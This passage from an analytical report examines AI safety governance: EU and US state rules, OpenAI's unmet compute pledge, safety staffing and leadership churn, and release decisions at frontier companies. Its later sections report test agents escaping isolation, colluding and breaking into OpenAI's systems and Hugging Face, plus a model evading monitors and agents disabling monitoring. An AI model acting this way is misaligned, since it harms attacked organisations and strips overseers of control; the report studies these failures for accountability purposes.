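The European Commission's code comes closest to requiring both an owner and a budget. Companies that sign its safety chapter make ten commitments. The eighth contains the four roles that closely match the three lines model: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The executives who own the risks also manage the response to serious incidents, and must make the managers below them responsible for the parts those managers run. This delegation should make it less likely that an executive has the title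 while nobody who trains or tests the models knows what to do.

The code requires the supporting and monitoring to be done by an executive outside research and product development. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer could do this job, but Anthropic's policy alone doesn't guarantee that the officer is such an executive. OpenAI's public document doesn't identify who does the job. These omissions don't show that either company is breaking the code, because OpenAI's document is only a public summary and a company can fulfil the measure in another way if its arrangements are suitable. Smaller companies can use a simpler structure.

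Commitment 8 also requires the company's management bodies to oversee the allocation of staff, money, information and computing power to this work. This is stronger than a promise by the safety team alone, because the people who approve the company's budget have to consider whether safety gets enough. Resources should be "appropriate" to the risks, which leaves room for argument. But a fixed minimum would also have problems, since ten testers might be plenty for a small model and far too few for one that can run a cyberattack unaided.

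The third part of the commitment is a "healthy risk culture", meaning that people take a reasoned and balanced approach to risk. The code gives examples of what this might look like:

- Leaders explain the framework clearly to staff.
- Staff can question decisions about severe risks.
- Pay and other incentives discourage excessive risk-taking, and risk assessors have enough independence to be unbiased.
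- Anonymous surveys find that staff know how to raise concerns and feel comfortable doing so.
- People use the internal reporting channels, and the company acts on what they report.
- The company tells workers every year about its protection for whistleblowers and does not retaliate against them.

The incentives example supports the multitask model's advice not to tie a head of safety's bonus to the launch date. The surveys are also a good idea, but the students in Darley and Latané's study show why a company shouldn't rely too much on surveys.

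The code is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025, so it has to show by other means that it complies with the Act. xAI signed only the safety chapter. The Commission's AI Office supervises the companies, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

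### What three American states require

#### California

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, puts its main duties on developers that have used more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

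The framework must describe the company's danger thresholds, safeguards and use of outside assessors, as well as the "internal governance practices" that ensure the company carries out these processes. The law does not require an accountable owner, a separate safety budget or an internal auditor, so a company can choose a structure as concentrated as OpenAI's or as dispersed as Google's.

It is a little more specific about decision gates. A company must explain how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company. But the company still sets its own test for that decision, and it doesn't need the state's approval.

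A large developer breaks the law if it does any of the following:

- fails to publish or submit a required document
- makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about how it follows its framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith
- fails to report a critical safety incident on time
- fails to comply with its own framework

Under SB 53, companies normally have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation. Causing a disaster is not in itself a violation, so a company that fully followed an inadequate framework could still comply with SB 53, though it might face claims under other laws.

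California's maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, which is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company covered. A company with $10 billion in revenue could face an EU fine of up to $300 million, 300 times as much. California's fines therefore put little direct financial pressure on companies, and publicity from a successful case might matter more.

SB 53 also bars retaliation against employees who work on severe risks and report certain dangers or violations. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and inform officers and directors about reports every quarter. Embedded safety staff can therefore raise a concern that reaches the board without their manager's agreement.

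#### The incentive to promise less

Making companies follow their own frameworks gives them a reason to keep those frameworks vague. Suppose one company promises that 30 specialists will test every model for six weeks, and another promises "appropriate" testing. If both use 20 specialists for four weeks, only the first has clearly broken its promise. That company might then rewrite its framework, which the law allows as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

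OpenAI and Anthropic both keep their legal compliance documents separate from their main safety policies, because the laws define risks differently from the companies and a policy written to satisfy every jurisdiction would be long and hard to use. But this separation may leave the most ambitious commitments outside the framework that California can enforce. The ban on misleading statements offers some protection, since it could still apply to a company that falsely claimed to be following its voluntary policy on catastrophic risk.

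Legislators could require companies to publish certain facts regardless of what they have promised, such as how many safety testers they have and who approved a release. Companies would find it harder to avoid such a rule by wording their promises cautiously. But a headcount can become a target in itself, as could Boeing's required safety spending.

#### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It closely follows California's approach and will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee these developers, and the state has already opened registration. The attorney general can sue companies that make false statements or fail to file required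 reports, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

The dedicated office may be the most important difference. SB 53 relies heavily on an attorney general who has many other laws to enforce. Staff who deal with the same few AI developers every year should be more likely to notice that a company has quietly removed a safety post or weakened a threshold. They could also come to accept the companies' assumptions, as long-serving reviewers sometimes do.

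Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) explains that it is the first state law to require independent audits of large frontier developers, which will take place every year from 2028. Auditors can compare a company's claims with its budgets, meeting records and test results, which the SaferAI researchers could not do. How much the audits achieve will depend partly on how specific the companies' frameworks are. An auditor can count testers if a company has promised 30 of them, but to check a promise of "sufficient resources", the auditor has to decide what would have been sufficient and defend that judgement against the company's own experts.

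## Safety leaders and safety resources at AI companies

Even a numerical promise can be hard to check. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a stated share of its computing power for safety research, but defined the promise so loosely that outsiders still can't be certain whether it was kept.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team that would try to work out, within four years, how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Its leaders were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. Alignment is research on making AI systems do what people intend.

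OpenAI worded the pledge in two ways. Near the top of the announcement, OpenAI said it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to aligning superintelligence. "Compute" means computing power, mostly time on specialised chips.

The words "to date" seem to limit the pledge to what OpenAI had secured by July 2023, excluding chips it bought later. News reports soon omitted the phrase, including one in the South China Morning Post, whose readers could easily have thought the pledge covered future purchases.

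The timing was unclear even inside the company. A person familiar with the team's work told Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that nobody had explained whether the team would get 20% every year, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of the total in the fourth. The choice makes an enormous difference. Suppose a company has 100 units of computing power in the first year and its supply triples every year:

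| Meaning of the pledge | Units in year 1 | Units in year 4 | Total over four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the original supply every year | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| 5% of the original supply every year | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| 1% of the original supply for three years, then 17% | 1 | 17 | 20 |
| 20% of whatever the company has each year | 20 | 540 | 800 |

The largest total is 40 times the smallest. OpenAI also pledged the computing power to the problem, not only to the new team, and said it expected many teams to contribute, so it could have counted some work done elsewhere in the company toward the pledge.

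#### What the team received

Six people familiar with the Superalignment team told Kahn that it never received close to 20%. Its computing power came from OpenAI's ordinary budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra chips between budget meetings, but senior managers routinely turned them down. The team still published some research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one. One of Kahn's sources said the shortage held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

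The New Yorker later put the team's share of compute at around 1% to 2%, on OpenAI's oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew. When Leike resigned in May 2024, he wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI disbanded the team, which then had about 25 people, less than a year after announcing it.

OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, answered Leike's wider criticism. They thanked him, agreed that safety work had to keep up with each new model, and favoured testing models in development over theoretical work on future ones. Kahn's report of their reply includes no explanation of what happened to the 20%.

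OpenAI could have offered only a weak defence based on the pledge's wording. A share of 1% or 2% fits the slowest schedule that Kahn's source described, and the four years do not end until July 2027. But OpenAI disbanded the team that was supposed to do most of the work, and managers had refused the team's requests when it was using far less than 20%. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have been responsible for making sure the company met the pledge.

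Kahn's sources were anonymous and mostly sympathetic to the team, and they disagreed about the cause of its computing shortage. Five said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman and Altman returned within days. Another said the team had been short of chips from the beginning. Sutskever did not return to work after Altman was reinstated, and the sources said nobody else on the team had enough influence to win arguments over computing power.

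### What would have made the pledge checkable

The pledge might have worked better if OpenAI had written something like this:

- Until June 2027, alignment research will get at least 5 million hours a quarter on the company's best chips, or the equivalent on older ones.
- The head of alignment decides which projects qualify. Work that also makes models more capable does not count.
- If an executive refuses a request that is within the limit, the board hears about it within a week.
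- An outside auditor publishes the total every quarter.

The 5 million figure is invented, but a fixed quarterly amount would have fit OpenAI's budget cycle and ruled out leaving most of the work until the fourth year. The adjustment for older chips matters if the New Yorker is right about the hardware. The rule on refusals would have given Leike someone to appeal to after Sutskever stopped coming to work.

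*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how a company could produce such figures. The company would log every job on its chips, including the chip type, hours used, model and user. It would then adjust for the power of each chip, sort the jobs into capability research and other work, and publish audited totals. Dean and Larsen designed the method to verify a slowdown in AI development. They warn that the basic version would not withstand a company determined to cheat, but estimate that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. That should be accurate enough to expose a company that promised 20% and delivered 2%.

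One objection to fixed amounts is that nobody knows in advance how much computing power safety research can use well. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) addresses this with an economic model in which a company divides its chips among capability research, safety research and customers. Among the simple rules Gan tested, committing early to a share for safety had little downside unless the safety work also made models more capable. The model also supports doing safety research early if the chips come from the customers' share, because what researchers learn reduces later danger. These results depend on assumptions about how quickly safety research produces benefits, a rate nobody has measured well.

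Gan's model also highlights that OpenAI did not say who would give up the chips. Unless someone decides this, a safety team has to compete for chips with customers and other researchers every quarter.

### Newer figures on computing power

In September 2026 Anthropic began to publish the kind of information that OpenAI's pledge lacked. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers, among other things, how the company allocates its computing power. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety. The share was 12% for research that AI carried out itself. Anthropic classed work as capability research if it advanced safety and capability equally, so the true shares may be higher.

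The 6% is a share of research computing, which excludes the chips that serve customers, so it can't be compared directly with OpenAI's 20%. If research used half of a company's computing power, 6% of research computing would be 3% of the total. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* describes the figures more loosely, as the share of Anthropic's computing resources that went to safety monitoring. News reports had described OpenAI's pledge in similarly loose terms.

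One week is a small sample, and Anthropic has not promised to keep the share at any particular level. But it plans to publish the measurements regularly and let outside evaluators check them, so a fall from 6% to 3% would at least be visible.

OpenAI has given less detail. Altman said in August 2026 that the company had "shifted a lot of compute" to alignment research and new monitoring systems, in an interview quoted by thezvi. The 20% figure OpenAI has published since then is the extra cost of monitoring certain models and is unrelated to the 2023 pledge. OpenAI's supply of chips has grown so much that it may by now have used more compute on alignment than a fifth of what it had in July 2023, but outsiders cannot tell whether it has.

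### How many people work on safety

The companies also do not publish how many safety staff they employ. For a Bloomberg column that Mint republished in March 2026, the research firm Glass.ai estimated that 373 people worked full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. The four companies had more than 11,000 employees, so at most 3.4% of them worked full time on safety.

Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other public sources for people doing safety work. Its count was broad, including temporary safety fellows and people in bug bounty programmes, who may not be employees. But it probably missed staff who say little about their work online, especially at companies where many people share the title "member of technical staff".

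OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic objected that the estimates were too low, and xAI did not reply. Anthropic said the figure of 119 for its staff "materially understates" the number of people whose daily work is reducing risks from advanced AI, because safety is part of all its key teams. The objection is reasonable because an engineer who trains a model to refuse dangerous requests may not have "safety" in their job title. But none of the companies offered a better number. Even if Glass.ai missed half the relevant people, the share would still be below 7%.

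The estimate also combines very different jobs, from aligning models with human values to preventing chatbots from worsening users' mental health, so it can't show how many people work on the catastrophic risks in the companies' safety frameworks. A headcount doesn't show whether staff have enough resources, either. The Superalignment team, for example, had about 25 people but too few chips.

### Who has led safety at OpenAI

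OpenAI has changed its safety leaders and teams often. Obsolete, a newsletter by a freelance journalist, and The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* trace most of the changes:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| July 2023 | Sutskever and Leike start the Superalignment team |
| December 2023 | OpenAI sets up the Preparedness team to track catastrophic risks. Aleksander Mądry is its first head |
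| May 2024 | Sutskever and Leike leave, and OpenAI disbands Superalignment |
| July 2024 | OpenAI moves Mądry to research on AI reasoning, and Joaquin Quiñonero Candela takes over Preparedness |
| September 2024 | Joshua Achiam becomes head of a new Mission Alignment team |
| October 2024 | Miles Brundage resigns, and OpenAI disbands his AGI Readiness team |
| Late 2024 | Johannes Heidecke succeeds Lilian Weng as head of safety systems |
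| March 2025 | Candela leaves Preparedness to work on healthcare |
| February 2026 | Dylan Scandinaro joins from Anthropic as head of Preparedness. OpenAI disbands Mission Alignment |
| July 2026 | Heidecke leaves. Safety teams now report to Mia Glaese, vice president of research and safety, with Saachi Jain as interim head of safety systems |

The job of OpenAI's Mission Alignment team was to promote the company's mission of making AI benefit everyone, although some reports treat the team as the successor to Superalignment. It had seven employees when OpenAI disbanded it, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*.

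The changes at Preparedness matter more for accountability. Three people led it in under three years, none of them for a full year, and the post seems to have been empty for about ten months after Candela left. By contrast, a British bank that unexpectedly loses a senior manager has 12 weeks to apply for approval of a replacement.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete that the company had brought all safety governance together under the Safety Advisory Group, then chaired by Sandhini Agarwal, and had spread the practical work across several teams. The work therefore had an owner, but OpenAI's published framework did not name her or the group's other members. One former employee wrote to Obsolete that it was never clear to them which promises OpenAI had made, whether it had kept them or which staff were handling them.

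#### One vice president for research and safety

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, wrote to staff about the July 2026 change in a memo that Zeff saw for Wired. Chen said that OpenAI was training models much faster and releasing them more often, which had created "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". He wanted safety staff to have an earlier and more direct say in decisions about models, products and launches, which is the main argument for embedding them.

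Critics argue for independence on the usual grounds that safety staff who report to a research leader have less power to delay or block a product. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit* raises the question of who can push back when the safest decision conflicts with the wish to release something new.

The new arrangement could help with the problem Leike had, because an executive in charge of both research and safety may be able to move chips between them without a dispute. But whenever she moves chips to safety, she slows the research she is also responsible for. It would help to know whether Jain can take a disagreement with Glaese to the board. Under the European Commission's code, Glaese could own severe risks, but someone outside research would have to monitor them.

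#### Is there still a Preparedness team?

The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness, its team for assessing catastrophic model risks, at the end of July, weeks after OpenAI's agents attacked another company's systems. OpenAI denied disbanding the team. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), a spokesperson said that the leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain, whom the spokesperson called head of safety.

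According to both accounts, senior staff in different areas now own different risks. That may suit the expertise each risk requires, but somebody has to assess the risks together, which nobody did for the Osprey's hazards. Jain can do this if she does have authority over all three leaders. Scandinaro, the former head of Preparedness, moved to a narrower job studying AI that improves itself.

OpenAI slowed work on its next model in early August because of the model's hacking abilities, so OpenAI could still act on safety concerns after the reorganisation. But it has not said who decided to slow the work.

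### How reorganisations affect safety staff

Interviews with people who worked on AI ethics before the recent growth in frontier safety teams suggest that frequent reorganisation is harmful in itself. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali and colleagues, 2023) studied technology workers whose job was to bring ethics into product development. The workers struggled to get attention in companies organised around launches, and their results were hard to measure in companies that rewarded measurable goals. Repeated reorganisations also disrupted the knowledge and personal relationships they relied on. For example, a worker who has persuaded a product manager to take her seriously has to start again when either of them moves.

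Two years earlier, Rakova and colleagues had interviewed people in similar roles for *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality*. The interviewees described unclear accountability, badly aligned incentives, and companies that acted mainly in response to outside pressure. Both studies rely on what a fairly small number of workers said about their employers, and they mostly concern harms such as unfair treatment, not catastrophes. Even so, the complaints are very similar to those of OpenAI's former staff.

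### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI

Anthropic has kept a single named post for its safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, held it first. In October 2024 Anthropic announced that Jared Kaplan, another co-founder and its chief science officer, would succeed him. Founders have the kind of influence that OpenAI's Superalignment team lost when Ilya Sutskever left, and a chief executive would find it awkward to sideline one. But founders also tend to own a large stake in the company, and a chief science officer has a strong interest in the research he is supposed to check.

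Google DeepMind assigns responsibility for safety mainly to councils. In April 2025, the company said that Shane Legg, a co-founder, led its AGI Safety Council. Journalists have reported much less about changes in Google DeepMind's safety leadership than about changes in OpenAI's. That could mean its teams are more stable, or just that fewer people there talk to reporters.

xAI is the most extreme case. Jimmy Ba, a co-founder who led both research and safety, left in February 2026, when half of the company's 12 founders had gone, according to Fortune (2026). A former employee told The Verge that "there is zero safety whatsoever in the company", as quoted in The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*. Another source called safety at xAI a "dead org".

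Elon Musk, who runs xAI, replied that "everyone's job is safety". He argued that Tesla and SpaceX, his car and rocket companies, make the safest products in the world without large independent safety departments, CryptoRank reports. He has a point that a separate department can give everyone else an excuse to ignore safety. But Tesla's cars have to meet government safety standards, and NASA's independently funded engineers checked the SpaceX capsule before astronauts flew in it. xAI gets much less outside checking. The experiments on AI agents found that making every programmer responsible for safety did not reliably make a team safer.

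Making everyone responsible for safety does not help if managers punish people for acting on that responsibility. Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, alleges in a lawsuit that the company fired him in September 2025 before he could present safety concerns to its leaders, according to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026). His claim also seems at odds with xAI's published framework, in which the company said it intended to name an owner for each major risk.

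### Reading the departures

When several safety researchers left OpenAI in 2024, Lawfare published an argument that the departures were a warning. According to the argument, OpenAI was one of the best places to reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe, so researchers who believed AI could be catastrophic would leave only if the company had clearly stopped supporting safety work.

John Schulman, who led alignment work at OpenAI, left for Anthropic in August 2024. A researcher might join a rival because they think it would give them more chips, but people also leave because of illness, money or a better job, and some are forced out. OpenAI dismissed three researchers in 2026 and accused them of passing confidential information to an AI safety organisation, according to Kommersant's *Глава отдела безопасности OpenAI покинул компанию*.

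Safety departures also need to be compared with turnover across the company. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI lost its heads of safety systems and ethics, but also its chief revenue officer and a former chief operating officer. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* attributes much of the wider turnover to a change of strategy before the company goes public. The losses of 2024 are harder to explain as ordinary turnover. Fortune (2024) reports that, by that August, about half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left within months. Even a company with 20% annual turnover would lose only about 10% of its staff in six months. OpenAI may have replaced those staff since, and it told Bloomberg's columnist that its safety teams were large and growing.

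Departing employees' accounts of their work are usually more informative than the departures themselves. David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI in the autumn of 2026, had helped draft its Preparedness Framework and overseen safety reports for 12 launches. He wrote that the company was not taking enough care as it "sprints from one launch to the next", according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary.

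Complaints have also come from Anthropic. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research there, left in February 2026 and wrote of constant "pressures to set aside what matters most". He and Robinson both knew the work directly, but people who resign in protest are more likely to write about it than satisfied colleagues who stay.

Former employees' silence is also hard to interpret, because until May 2024 OpenAI made departing staff sign agreements under which they could lose their shares in the company if they criticised it. Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares and would change the agreements, but some of the people who spoke to Kahn stayed anonymous because they feared losing theirs.

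## How release gates at AI companies have worked in practice

AI companies say little about how they divide staff and chips, but they can't easily hide from customers that a model is late or restricted. Enough is public about several release decisions since 2025 to compare each company's rule with what it did.

### A week of tests in 2025

In February 2025 Anthropic was about to release Claude 3.7 Sonnet when its safety staff warned the chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the model might help people make biological weapons. Rivals were preparing their own models, and Amodei was closing an investment round that valued Anthropic at more than $61 billion, but he told the team to take the time it needed for proper tests, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which retells a Bloomberg account.

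Anthropic's policy sorted models into levels, and every model the company had released before Claude 3.7 Sonnet was at level 2 or below. A level 2 model might give advice on making weapons, but not reliably or in more detail than a web search. A level 3 model could significantly help someone with basic technical knowledge make weapons. Anthropic could release a level 3 model only with better security and filters for dangerous answers, and if those weren't ready, it had to weaken the model or postpone the release. After almost a week, the testers concluded that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it.

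This is fairly good evidence of a working gate. Anthropic had written the limit in advance, safety staff could reach the person in charge, and he accepted a delay that he later called "painful". But the delay lasted only about a week, and the test results were what the company had hoped for. The case doesn't show what Amodei would have done if the result had been level 3 and no safeguards had been ready.

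### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, matched each level of dangerous capability with a set of safeguards. If the safeguards weren't ready before a model reached the next level, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment. Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. GovAI's researchers describe these differences:

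| Subject | Earlier policy | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready in time | Pause development and deployment | No general promise to pause |
| Security strong enough to stop governments stealing a model's weights | Anthropic's own commitment for a future level | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| Models that can do AI research | Anthropic had to show it had reduced the risks once a model could replace an entry-level remote researcher | The threshold is a model that could fit two years of AI progress into one, and the "strong argument" for safety is a recommendation to the industry |
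| Rivals with weaker safeguards | Anthropic started from strong safeguards and could lower them | Anthropic starts from weaker ones and raises them if rivals do or if it has a clear lead |
| Safeguards already in use for level 3 | Required | Anthropic keeps them whatever its rivals do |

The old promise was weaker than many people thought. A footnote in the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer coming close to causing a catastrophe. The second version had a much wider exception. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another company was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection, though Anthropic would also have to press the US government to regulate. GovAI's researchers say Anthropic gave the impression that the promise was binding and didn't correct people who believed it.

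Anthropic's main reason for the change was that the danger depends on what every leading developer does. If Anthropic paused alone, less careful companies could take the lead, and it would lose its ability to do useful safety research. It also argued that the old policy discouraged honesty. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could mean very expensive safeguards or a pause, so the company had a reason to decide that the model hadn't. Managers of US military programmes face a similar temptation when rating hazards.

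The researchers worry most that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have been a believable warning to everyone else, because it would have required a sacrifice. If Anthropic reports high risk but releases the model anyway, the report will probably attract much less attention. They suggest that Anthropic could have added firm but relatively undemanding promises, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or board approval for models above a certain capability.

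They still came to view the update more favourably than they had at first. They thought Anthropic was unlikely ever to pause under the old policy. If it had kept the promise and used the exception, it would have been tempted to argue that its model added little to the danger even when that was untrue.

#### Does a rewrite mean the gate failed?

A company has to be able to correct a bad gate. Anthropic would have strengthened its gate by replacing an unreliable weapons test with a better one, but in February 2026 it mainly changed what happens after a bad result, which is harder to defend as a correction. Rewriting a rule also hides more than granting a waiver, which leaves the old rule in place so that reviewers can count the exceptions and see how far each one departs from it.

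The promise to pause is no longer in force, but Anthropic built its level 3 safeguards under the old policy. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of the policy, says this took a great deal of effort. The gate seems to have worked where the safeguards were demanding but feasible. Anthropic removed it where it thought that meeting the requirements on its own would be too burdensome. This is a serious limitation, because the most dangerous models are likely to need the most demanding safeguards.

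### OpenAI's tests without safeguards

OpenAI's most serious known failure of 2026 happened during testing, not a release. In July, while OpenAI was testing several models' hacking abilities, AI agents escaped from their isolated test environment and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Agents running a research model built only for internal use did most of this, but agents running another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part.

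OpenAI's rules focused on the wrong stage to prevent this. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) required safeguards during development only for models rated Critical. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High, so the framework did not require safeguards for an internal test of the model.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the tests ran without several protections that customers' versions of the models had. OpenAI already used monitors to read models' written reasoning in many training runs and most internal coding work, but not in these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. This may be generous, since OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to improve the monitors.

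OpenAI also missed early warnings. In late May one of its teams noticed an agent using the internet when it should not have been able to. On 5 July, after agents had caused an outage, the company opened a security incident, but the leaders handling it did not know how significant the earlier behaviour was. After engineers made repairs, OpenAI resumed the tests, in effect restarting dangerous work without using evidence its staff had held for more than five weeks.

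OpenAI is now setting clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. It presumably had some rules on this before July, but they weren't clear enough to work under pressure.

#### What the outside investigators could examine

OpenAI (2026) announced in July that its board's Safety and Security Committee was overseeing the review of the incident. The company also invited two staff from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI's premises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated although they were supposed to be isolated, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

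The investigation covered the agents' behaviour, so it reveals little about the people who were supposed to control them. It did not cover OpenAI's own investigation, OpenAI's planned fixes or the earlier incidents during training. By contrast, the Starliner inquiry examined who made which decisions.

METR took no payment, but it used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for its experiments. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, and METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report notes this. The investigators stand by their findings, but admit that concern about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in affected some judgement calls in drafting. These disclosures make the report more credible, but investigators who need a company's invitation are in a weaker position than those with a legal right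 to enter.

#### California's allegations

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. His office alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Bonta blames a culture he says puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. The state also alleges that OpenAI misled the public, created a public nuisance and broke a law against unfair or fraudulent business practices.

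The state still has to prove these allegations. OpenAI's spokesperson said the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the reports and stronger safeguards OpenAI has produced since July, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

OpenAI's published account partly supports the state's case, since it describes missing safeguards and warnings that nobody escalated properly. But OpenAI also says that it had tested the isolated environment and that the agents got out by combining previously unknown flaws. The court may have to decide whether a company that builds models to find unknown flaws should have expected them to find some in that environment.

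The state wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up any profits from the conduct. That could cost OpenAI far more than a fine under SB 53. A court order might also place the company under outside supervision, on terms it could not change.

### How OpenAI approved Astra

A few weeks after the attack, OpenAI had to use the strictest part of its framework for the first time. The model was Astra, which had no part in the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's announcements give this sequence:

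| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI announced or did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | It could not rule out that Astra had Critical hacking abilities, and was pausing internal work with Astra that did not meet new security requirements |
| 18 August | It had paused trial-and-error training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold |
| 28 August | It restarted the large run after putting new security requirements in place |
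| 1 September | Astra did meet the Critical threshold, and its safeguards were sufficient for release |
| 3 September | It released the model as GPT-6 Astra |

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes only preliminary evidence for the rating, but the company tightened its controls without waiting for proof. It did so even though a lower rating would have spared it some expensive work, which was the incentive Anthropic had complained about.

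The evidence for the final rating seems strong. Astra scored 100% on a public test of its ability to exploit known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built another test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Experts then watched it find and exploit unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system. These results are in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

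It is harder to tell how much of the August slowdown the framework caused. OpenAI links the two-week pause in training to the Hugging Face incident, but told reporters that its new measures weren't simply a reaction to it, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Without the attack, the Critical rating might have led to a shorter pause, or none. When OpenAI restarted work, it moved safety and alignment projects into the new secure environments first, it reported on 18 August, so for once product work had to wait behind safety work.

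#### The evidence for release

OpenAI's framework required safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The company pointed to improvements over GPT-5.6 Sol:

- In tests of attempts to get forbidden hacking help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%.
- In a test based on the July incident, Sol without its usual safeguards tried to attack the surrounding systems 56% of the time. Astra never did.
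- In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, monitors flagged Astra for more serious misbehaviour about half as often as Sol.

OpenAI also limited access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers at first, and added monitors that can stop suspicious activity. The gate therefore changed how OpenAI released the model as well as when. OpenAI now has a decision gate at the stage where the July tests had exposed a weakness. Models like Astra must pass an alignment test before the company's own staff can use them.

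Monitoring was one of the protections that justified the release, but OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to. It also reports that Astra was less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning. According to California's lawsuit, OpenAI reported in early October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

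OpenAI deserves credit for publishing an unfavourable result on launch day, but the approval is hard to judge from outside. Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of the forbidden requests. Other filters might have stopped many of those, and the framework sets no maximum failure rate. All three comparisons were with Sol, and Astra could be safer than its predecessor without being safe enough for its greater abilities.

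Neither September announcement names the person who approved the release. Under the framework, that person would have been the chief executive or someone he chose. The announcements also don't give the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, so readers can't tell whether the group wanted more time or stronger safeguards.

### Anthropic's November measures

Nine months after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic slowed down anyway. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out three measures:

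- Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted the time to improve security and alignment.
- It paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.
- For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research to make future models more capable.

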